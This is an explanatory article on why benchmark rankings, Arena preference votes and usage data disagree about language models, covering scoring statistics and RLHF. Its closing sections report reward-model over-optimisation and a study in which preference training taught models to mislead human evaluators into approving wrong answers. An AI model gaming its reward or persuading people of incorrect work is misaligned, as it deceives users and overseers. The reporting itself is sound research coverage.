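# Why the AI model that leads the benchmarks is often not the one users prefer

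## Test scores and user votes: how models are ranked

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they answer written requests in writing. Several hundred compete for users. People can judge which is best by test results, people's votes or which models people keep using, and the top model often differs among the three.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A preference vote is a person's choice between two models' replies to the same prompt, usually made without knowing which model wrote which. The best-known collector of such votes is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, distinguishes evaluations that check replies against a known answer, such as a set of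 arithmetic problems, from those that rely on what people prefer, as Arena does. It argues for votes because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, and because a fixed test can leak over time into the text from which later models learn.

### From text predictor to product

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some reasoning. The trained network still only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

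Post-training is all the training after that. Developers train the model on sample conversations, tasks with checkable solutions, and examples of what to decline. They also use preference training, which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

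A company can add safeguards to a model by training it to refuse some requests and by running separate filters that block flagged prompts and replies. Evaluators often treat safeguards as a separate subject. For example, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

The last part of the deployed product is the software around the model, which includes the company's standing instructions, the setting for how long the model reasons before replying, web search and other tools. A harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop to act in, so it can work through a long job step by step. Rankings differ in how much of the product they cover. Arena (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice on its text board, at 1503 with the "High" setting and at 1496 without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*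 (2026) records coding entries such as GPT-5.5 with "codex-harness" in the name, and votes on those entries apply to the model and harness together.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 jobs that a model has to do by typing commands into a computer terminal. Automatic checks pass or fail the finished work. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs every job three times, and under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* each attempt counts as 1 or 0. The score, known as pass@1, is the average:

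pass@1 = (number of successful attempts) / (number of attempts)

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% when Artificial Analysis tested it, or 117 successes in 198 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, or 103 successes. The gap of seven percentage points is a difference of 14 successes.

Sixty-six jobs are also a small sample of what people do in a terminal, so a score near 59% has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 12 points either way, depending on how often the three attempts at a job have the same result. Comparing two models job by job narrows the margin somewhat, since both were given the same jobs. The US standards institute NIST has proposed statistical methods for calculating such margins on benchmark scores and tried them on 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices "are only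 beginning to emerge".

The scoring rule can affect a score more than the choice of model does. AutomationBench-AA is a set of 657 office workflows, such as updating sales records across several business applications. One scoring rule gives partial credit for each objective completed, but zero for any workflow in which the model does something forbidden. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% under this rule, and 41.6% under a stricter one that counts a workflow only if the model completes every objective without a violation. The nearest competitor that Artificial Analysis names also changes, from Grok 4.6 (66.7%) under the lenient rule to Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) under the strict one.

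A composite index averages several benchmarks into one score, using chosen weights. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These average 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the same scores would give a total of 29.0.

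The data don't determine the weights, so Artificial Analysis has to choose them. Version 4.3 of the index gave 30% to agent tasks, 30% to general tests and 20% each to coding and science. The company also replaces tests when they become too easy for the models, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 had 60 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 in June, and 50 points on version 4.3.

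Test scores can also depend partly on what are effectively preference votes, cast by AI models instead of users. AA-Briefcase, an evaluation that makes up 15% of the current index, gives models long office projects and grades their work partly by having other AI models choose the better of two submissions, once for the depth of the analysis and once for how professional it looks.

### How votes become an Arena score

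On Arena, a user types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their replies side by side without names. The user can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one model seems better. The names appear only after the user votes, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't affect the rankings. The site discards conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. It lists a public model once the rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

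Most of these conversations are short. Chiang and colleagues found that conversations in the first 240,000 votes averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into two-model battles, which have longer and harder prompts. These votes are biased towards the reply on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates both biases and subtracts them.

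Arena uses a statistical model to turn millions of such choices into one ranking. It first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. This suits human players, whose skill changes over time. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains the move to the related Bradley–Terry model. Most language models stay the same once released, and LMSYS had the full record of votes, so the order of the votes did not need to matter.

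The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single number for its strength, here its Arena score, *s*. The gap between two scores determines the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

If two models have equal scores, each has a predicted one-half chance of winning. The prediction depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding 50 points to every model wouldn't change it. The 400 and the starting level of 1,000 put the scores in the range familiar from chess, which LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls a "purely cosmetic transformation".

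A computer searches for the scores that make the votes people actually cast most probable. With only two models, the difference between their scores is s_A − s_B = 400 × log₁₀(wins of A / wins of B). With hundreds of models, the computer fits the scores to all the pairings at once, so even two models that rarely or never met can be ranked on the same list. This method assumes that one number describes a model's strength for every prompt and every voter. Arena can add further terms to the same equation, including a correction for length and formatting called style control.

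| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% |
| 24 points | 53.4% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

### What a 24-point lead amounts to

In one snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, a Google model is first with 1526 points and an Anthropic model is seventh with 1502. With a 24-point gap, the leader's expected share of the votes between the two is 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 534 in a thousand. A person who tried both on a handful of prompts would have trouble telling which one was ahead.

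How ties are counted changes the scores, though not by much. LMSYS treated a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. Roughly 23% of the leader's votes in the snapshot were ties, so a hundred votes would look more like 42 wins, 35 losses and 23 ties. If ties are left out, the gap on the Arena board grows to 30 points, which corresponds to the leader winning 54% of votes. A tie may not mean that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were ties. They found that ties were more common on very easy prompts and on prompts with one objective answer, but had almost nothing to do with how close the models' ratings were. Rating systems that ignored ties predicted later votes 1–3% better in relative terms.

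The scores are also estimates, so Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside each, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. The leader's score, based on 4,273 votes, has a margin of plus or minus 10 points, which puts it between 1516 and 1536. The seventh-place model's score, based on 20,511 votes, has a margin of plus or minus 5, which puts it between 1497 and 1507. The ranges do not overlap, so the leader's small lead over the seventh-place model is very probably real.

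First and second place are harder to separate. The runner-up scores 1522, plus or minus 5, a range that overlaps almost the whole lower half of the leader's. The four-point gap corresponds to 50.6% of votes, and telling that from an even split would take roughly 29,000 direct votes between the two models, compared with about 800 for a 24-point gap. For such cases Arena publishes a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could hold given all the models' intervals, and it counts any two models whose spreads overlap as tied. The top two both have a spread of 1 to 3, so they are tied. The spread for seventh place is 3 to 14, so under this rule even the leader's 24-point lead over that model is a tie. By 22 November 2026, with 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the board by seven points, which corresponds to 51% of votes.

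### Capability, reliability, preference and usefulness

"Best" can mean at least four things. Capability is what a model can do under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently the model does it across repeated tries, rewordings and long sessions. Preference is which reply people choose when they see two. Usefulness is whether the reply helped the person do what they set out to do.

Suppose someone wants to cancel a phone contract and asks two models for a letter, pasting in terms that require 30 days' notice before the renewal date. Model A works out the deadline correctly when the request is straightforward, but picks the wrong date one time in five when the terms are long and the question is vague. Its letters are courteous and well laid out, with a reassuring summary at the top. Model B nearly always finds the right date, and writes three dry lines. A test with clearly worded questions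 would rate the two about equal in capability, although B is more reliable. Many people shown both letters would vote for A, since few would work out the deadline themselves. The user finds out which letter was more useful a month later, when the phone company accepts the cancellation or bills for another year.

Benchmarks mostly measure capability, though they also measure some reliability when evaluators repeat the tasks. Capability and reliability can improve at different rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more reliable than models without that training, but that their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. Arena's votes measure what users prefer as they read the responses. Usefulness is the hardest of the four to observe because it usually shows after the chat has ended. Arena has moved some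 way towards measuring it with Agent Arena, a leaderboard it opened in June 2026 for models that carry out longer jobs. Arena records what users do there as well as how they vote, including whether they download the finished file, express disapproval or ask the model to try again.

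## How far the rankings disagree

In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text board with 1527 points, plus or minus 10. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, plus or minus 9, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's boards by the Chinese news site IT之家. That put it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four versions behind the latest Opus.

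The order was different on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second when it came out that week, five points above the older GPT-6 Astra. Carbon had 60 points.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Arena, text | Arena, front-end coding |
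|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1503 ±9 (7th) | 1824 ±16 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | not in the top 15 | 1766 ±15 (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1527 ±10 (1st) | 1769 ±15 (4th) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 1506 ±6 (5th) | 1819 ±11 (2nd) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | not in the top 15 | 1764 ±8 (7th) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 (October) | 1520 ±5 (2nd) | not in the top 10 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's absence from the top of the text board is weak evidence of what users think of it. The model was only days old, and IT之家 does not name it among the board's three newcomers, so it may not yet have had enough votes for Arena to list it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is a better test. It came out on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and Arena added it to the text board eight days later. By late November it had been collecting votes for ten weeks, but Arena's top 15, where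 the lowest score was 1493, included no OpenAI model.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the reverse case. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index in October, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. In the text votes, Argon led GPT-6 Astra by at least 27 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the votes between them.

### Votes that agree with the tests, and tests that disagree

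The front-end coding board is also based on people's votes, here between two working web pages or small applications. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 55 points on that board and would win about 58% of the votes between them, while Carbon would win 53% on the text board. So people do vote for the index leader when they judge front-end work. Fable 5.2 also leads Agent Arena, the board for longer jobs, at 27.4% above the average model. Opus 5.5 is next at 19.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is seventh at 13.9%.

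Different benchmarks also have different leaders. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but that Claude Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering tests alone, 167 to 164. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they called it bad at software engineering.

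At times one model has led nearly every ranking. On 7 July 2026 Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's text, code and agent boards, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It had also led the Intelligence Index since 9 June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In the first week of September it still led the text board, with 1507 points in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By late November its score was almost unchanged at 1504, but it was sixth because three Gemini 4 models, Meta's Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5 had entered above it.

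New models' scores also shift as votes come in. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Fable 5.2 had 1838 points on the front-end board for the week to 15 November, based on 1,215 votes, and 1824 a week later, based on 2,042. The 14-point fall is within the margin of error, but on the text board the same gap separates third place from about twelfth.

### What the correlation studies compared

A few leading models in one week are a small sample, but researchers have measured how well the rankings agree across many more models, usually with rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one list is the reverse of the other.

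Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, found very little agreement between benchmark rankings and preference rankings of large models. They started from the results of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of test scores for models that anyone can download. They took the test scores from five of its six benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and multi-step reasoning. For the preference rankings, they used reward models to score the replies to the 541 prompts in the sixth benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

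Among large models, those with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the simple average of benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.154 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking. The margin of error was ±0.165, so the true correlation could be zero. When two models were compared, the one with the higher benchmark average also ranked higher for helpfulness 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

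No person voted on these replies, so the result is evidence about people's preferences only as far as the reward models predict them well. The reward models don't agree closely with each other. A second reward model for helpfulness gave a correlation of 0.044, and two rankings for honesty gave 0.199 and 0.188.

Gutierrez and colleagues then tried to repair the average. A plain average counts every question equally. They gave each question *m* its own weight, so that a model's score became

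s_i = w₁x_i1 + w₂x_i2 + … + w_M x_iM

where x_im is model *i*'s result on question *m*. A computer then adjusted the weights to make the new scores follow the preference ranking. For every pair in which model *i* should rank above model *j*, it tried to reduce the penalty

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

which is close to zero when *i* is far ahead and grows steadily the further *i* falls behind. Questions on which the preferred models did better gained weight, and questions that had nothing to do with the preference lost it.

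The researchers learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on large ones. For models above 70 billion parameters, replacing equal weights with the learned ones raised the correlation from 0.154 to 0.707 and the share of pairs in the right order from 54% to 78%. Using only the task, out of 52, that best matched the preferences gave a correlation of 0.492. The test results therefore held a good deal of information about which replies the reward model would score higher, but equal weighting obscured it. The weights depend on which reward model supplied the ranking, though, and for the second helpfulness model the correlation reached only 0.333. The method also needs preference rankings for about 1,000 models and results on about 5,000 questions, unless someone can pick unusually informative models in advance.

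Remeli and Hardt got nearly the opposite result in *Correct Looks Better*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ranked between 10 and 27 models in two ways on each of five benchmarks whose questions have known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. The first ranking used accuracy. For the second, an AI judge chose the better of two models' answers without seeing the correct one, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores, as on Arena.

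The two rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79 on all five benchmarks. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, and it is easy to interpret when there are no ties:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of model pairs in a different order)

A tau of 0.79 thus means that about one pair in ten changes places. On four of the five benchmarks the figure was 6–9%.

In about 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges relied on superficial features, such as whether an answer got stuck repeating itself. Rankings built from those comparisons alone still correlated with accuracy (tau = 0.68). More accurate models apparently also write answers that look better when accuracy makes no difference.

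*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of more than 2,000 people on over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations, although a few evaluations, including some of safety, correlated negatively. But the study covered only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, and the larger models in a family tend to be better at most things, so a high correlation among them is weak evidence that benchmarks can distinguish between rival companies' best models.

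The results of the first two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different things. Remeli and Hardt compared accuracy with preference on the same questions, all of which had a right answer that a competent judge could often recognise. Gutierrez and colleagues compared scores in mathematics and science with preferences about replies to quite different prompts, and a model can be good at mathematics and science but mediocre at answering those prompts. Arena's text board is closer to the second comparison, since its voters supply their own prompts, which are often open-ended.

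### Why agreement fades among the leaders

A correlation also depends on how different the models are. Height predicts success at basketball very well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this restricted range. If two measures have a correlation *r* over all models, and the leaders' benchmark scores have a spread that is a fraction *u* of the full spread, the correlation among the leaders will be roughly

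r_leaders = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If benchmark scores and user preferences have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, the correlation among the leaders falls to 0.38 when their scores are a fifth as spread out as everyone's, and to 0.20 when they are a tenth as spread out. The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and preferences is the same at the top as elsewhere. We should therefore expect a low correlation among leading models even if users' tastes don't change there.

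The results of Gutierrez and colleagues partly fit this explanation. When they lowered the size cutoff for models from 70 billion parameters to 30 billion, the correlation with the first helpfulness ranking rose from 0.154 to 0.331. The correlation with the second stayed near zero, at 0.052, so a narrow range can't be the whole reason.

The top ten models on Arena's text board are only 26 points apart. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model further down, is 222 points below the leader and would win about 22% of the votes in a matchup between the two. The top ten on the front-end board are spread over 81 points, so voters there see larger differences among the leading models.

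Chance in the votes adds to the disagreement, but its effect varies across the ranking. Judging by the margins of error, chance accounts for only about 15% of the variance among the text board's top ten scores, and the Gemini models' lead is too large for it to explain. But the six models in fifth to tenth place are within five points of each other, no more than chance alone would produce, so their order provides almost no information to compare with a benchmark.

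There is a further reason why better models gain few votes, and it applies even when every question has a right answer. Suppose model A answers correctly 95% of the time and model B 90%. A voter always recognises a correct reply when the other is wrong, and otherwise chooses at random. Then

P(A wins) = 1/2 + (0.95 − 0.90)/2 = 52.5%

Model B makes twice as many mistakes as model A but scores only about 17 Arena points lower. Two weaker models with accuracies of 60% and 40% would be 70 points apart.

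A small difference in writing style can outweigh that lead. If the two models' mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is right in only 14% of comparisons. If voters favour B's style by 55 to 45 in the other 86%, B would win about 52% of all votes. Real voters also miss some errors, which helps B further.

A request for a wedding toast or advice about a quarrel may have no correct reply. Voters can still prefer one reply for good reasons, such as a better joke or a more perceptive question, but a test with an answer key doesn't measure those. This is probably part of why the text and front-end boards differ, since anyone who clicks a broken button on a web page can tell that it's broken.

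### Do individual users share one ranking?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested whether a single Arena score can represent all voters. It ranked the models separately for each of 115 active users in an early public set of Arena votes. With the Bradley–Terry method, the correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of the users. The paper concludes that most people's preferences bear little resemblance to the overall ranking.

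However, there is little data on each user. The 115 users were unusually active, chosen from 13,383 because each had voted at least 25 times, but they still averaged only 59 queries. The study covered 20 models, which can form 190 different pairs, so a typical user never saw most of the pairs. If 59 votes were spread evenly, each model would appear about six times. Even if the opponents' strengths were known exactly, six comparisons would at best fix a model's score to within about 280 points either way, so the personal ranking of someone who agreed perfectly with the majority would still be badly out of order.

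Gârbacea and colleagues also applied the Elo system to the same votes and found an average correlation of 0.43 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48). They suggest that Bradley–Terry picks up finer individual preferences that Elo averages away. A simpler explanation is that the two methods treat scarce data differently. Elo starts every model at 1000 and adjusts its score slightly after each vote, so a model with one win stays near the middle. Bradley–Terry in its basic form has no such starting score, and can rank a model first when it has won its only comparison. If users had no common order of preference, the Elo rankings should not show one either.

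People's tastes may still differ. The same study found large differences in what people asked about and how they wrote, and a programmer may well need a different model from a novelist. Researchers could measure how much of the remaining disagreement is taste by splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If someone's two rankings agree with each other no better than with the crowd's, the apparent personal taste is mostly noise. Each person cast too few votes for the average of 0.04 to be taken as the true level of agreement.

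### What people go on using

A third way to compare models is by whether people keep using them, which also reflects cost and speed. Most rankings leave these out, and Arena voters don't pay for the replies they compare. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis ranks it last of 73 comparable models on cost and next to last on time. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task, and the newer GPT-6.2 Sol matches Astra's score at about 15% of that cost.

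In everyday chat, voters notice very little difference between expensive models and cheaper ones. Arena lists a median cost of 24 cents per text task for Fable 5.2 and one cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scores four points lower. Someone who mostly wants emails rewritten has little reason to pay more than twenty times as much, but a company with a difficult programming problem might have one.

Waiting time also matters. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra took 200 seconds to begin its answer at its highest setting and about six seconds at medium, the default. It scored 57 on the index at the highest setting and 52 at medium. Many users will therefore have used a faster, somewhat weaker version than the one in the headline ranking.

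The largest public record of use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. It measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion of them in OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025). On average, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Cheaper models are often weaker, and the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, so it doesn't show that customers ignore price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run.

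Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), also based on OpenRouter data, found that new models gain users quickly and then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly take business from rivals, while others mostly bring in new use. Many applications use several models at once, which suggests that developers choose different models for different jobs rather than all looking for the same best one.

Habit also affects which models people use. The OpenRouter study followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who took up Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. The study's explanation is that these models were the first to do some job well enough, and customers who had built their work around them had little reason to switch. Continued use may therefore reflect the inconvenience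 of switching as well as the quality of the model.

Token counts are a flawed measure of popularity. A programmer whose agent runs all day can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions, and OpenRouter's counts exclude conversations in the companies' own apps. Token counts also favor wordy models. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index and GPT-6 Astra wrote 54 million, so the same work would register as about five times as much output for Fable 5.2.

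Users' own accounts can reveal problems that none of these counts measure. Less than two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback was negative. The newsletter describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. People who post their impressions of a new model are not a representative sample, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same at the launch, calling the models very smart and saying the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

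## What training on human preferences adds and takes away

Preference training is the most direct way for a company to make its model nicer to work with. It can greatly raise a model's share of votes while its test scores stay level or fall.

### From people's choices to a training signal

A lot of later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI researchers started from the company's GPT-3 model and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 hired labelers first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers.

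The labelers then compared replies. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of them, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a number, r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces the penalty

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_w is the reply the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. The σ term is the predicted chance that a labeler picks y_w, so the penalty is largest when the reward model gave y_w a very low chance. This is the Bradley–Terry equation that Arena uses, applied to single replies instead of whole models. A lead of one unit of reward corresponds to a predicted 73% of the votes, the same share as a lead of 174 points on Arena.

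Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training data 70% of the time, nearly as well as another labeler would have.

In the last step, the language model writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the language model to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

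where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to reply *y*, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began.

The first term is the predicted approval. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and β sets its strength (OpenAI's default was 0.02). Suppose every token in a 200-token reply becomes 5% more likely. The whole reply is then about 17,000 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is 9.8, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 0.2. The change improves the total score only if it raises the predicted approval by more than 0.2, enough to win 55% of votes against the old reply. The third term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

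Leaving out the third term, the model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

If people would choose one reply over another 52.5% of the time, its reward is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.02, training to the optimum multiplies the odds that the model gives that reply rather than the other by e⁵, or about 150. A very slight majority taste can therefore become something the model does nearly always, although real training usually stops well short of this optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, uses the same relation to train on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

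### The small model that people preferred

In an early case of people preferring a much smaller model, labelers preferred the replies of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The final training run of the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

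Part of the improvement was in the substance of the replies. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the text provided, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0, rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. They also rated both versions slightly below a GPT-3 trained only to imitate written answers. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks' focus on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

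### What the benchmarks lost

Preference training also lowered some of GPT-3's test scores. The paper called this an alignment tax, a loss of measured capability caused by training a model to be helpful, harmless or honest. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After imitating written answers | After preference training | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
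|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a text supports a claim (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows the effect of the γ term. While the model was learning from the reward model, the researchers also rewarded it for predicting passages of the kind it had first learned from. This recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how labelers rated the replies.

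A stronger drift penalty didn't work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its default still did not fully restore scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply lowered the predicted reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

Some of the drop in benchmark scores may also come from a change in answer format. Without worked examples in the prompt, the final InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples, they scored 33.3 and 35.3. DROP measures the overlap between a reply and a short target answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it gives the right number. A few examples show the model what form the answer should take.

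### When more reward means worse replies

The reward model only approximates what people want, and training can exploit its mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where a further increase in predicted reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between replies. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the replies were really improving.

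They measured how far the language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty, and worked with its square root, *d*. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true quality of the replies followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

For reinforcement learning, the method used for InstructGPT, it followed

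R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model, and quality at the start counts as zero. In both cases quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the predicted reward continues to climb. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted new results with up to 60,000.

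Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in true quality on replies unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if the longer reply was usually the better one in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as replies grow far too long. Random errors in the reward model alone would make true quality rise more slowly than predicted, but would never make it fall.

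Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem smaller. In these experiments, the drift penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. InstructGPT's labelers, however, gave poor ratings both to models trained with no drift penalty and to models trained with a very strong one. The best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

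DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Approval without accuracy

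Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, so their experiment could not show what happens when people misjudge a reply. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that with 45 paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. They judged replies from before and after preference training without knowing which was which.

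| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

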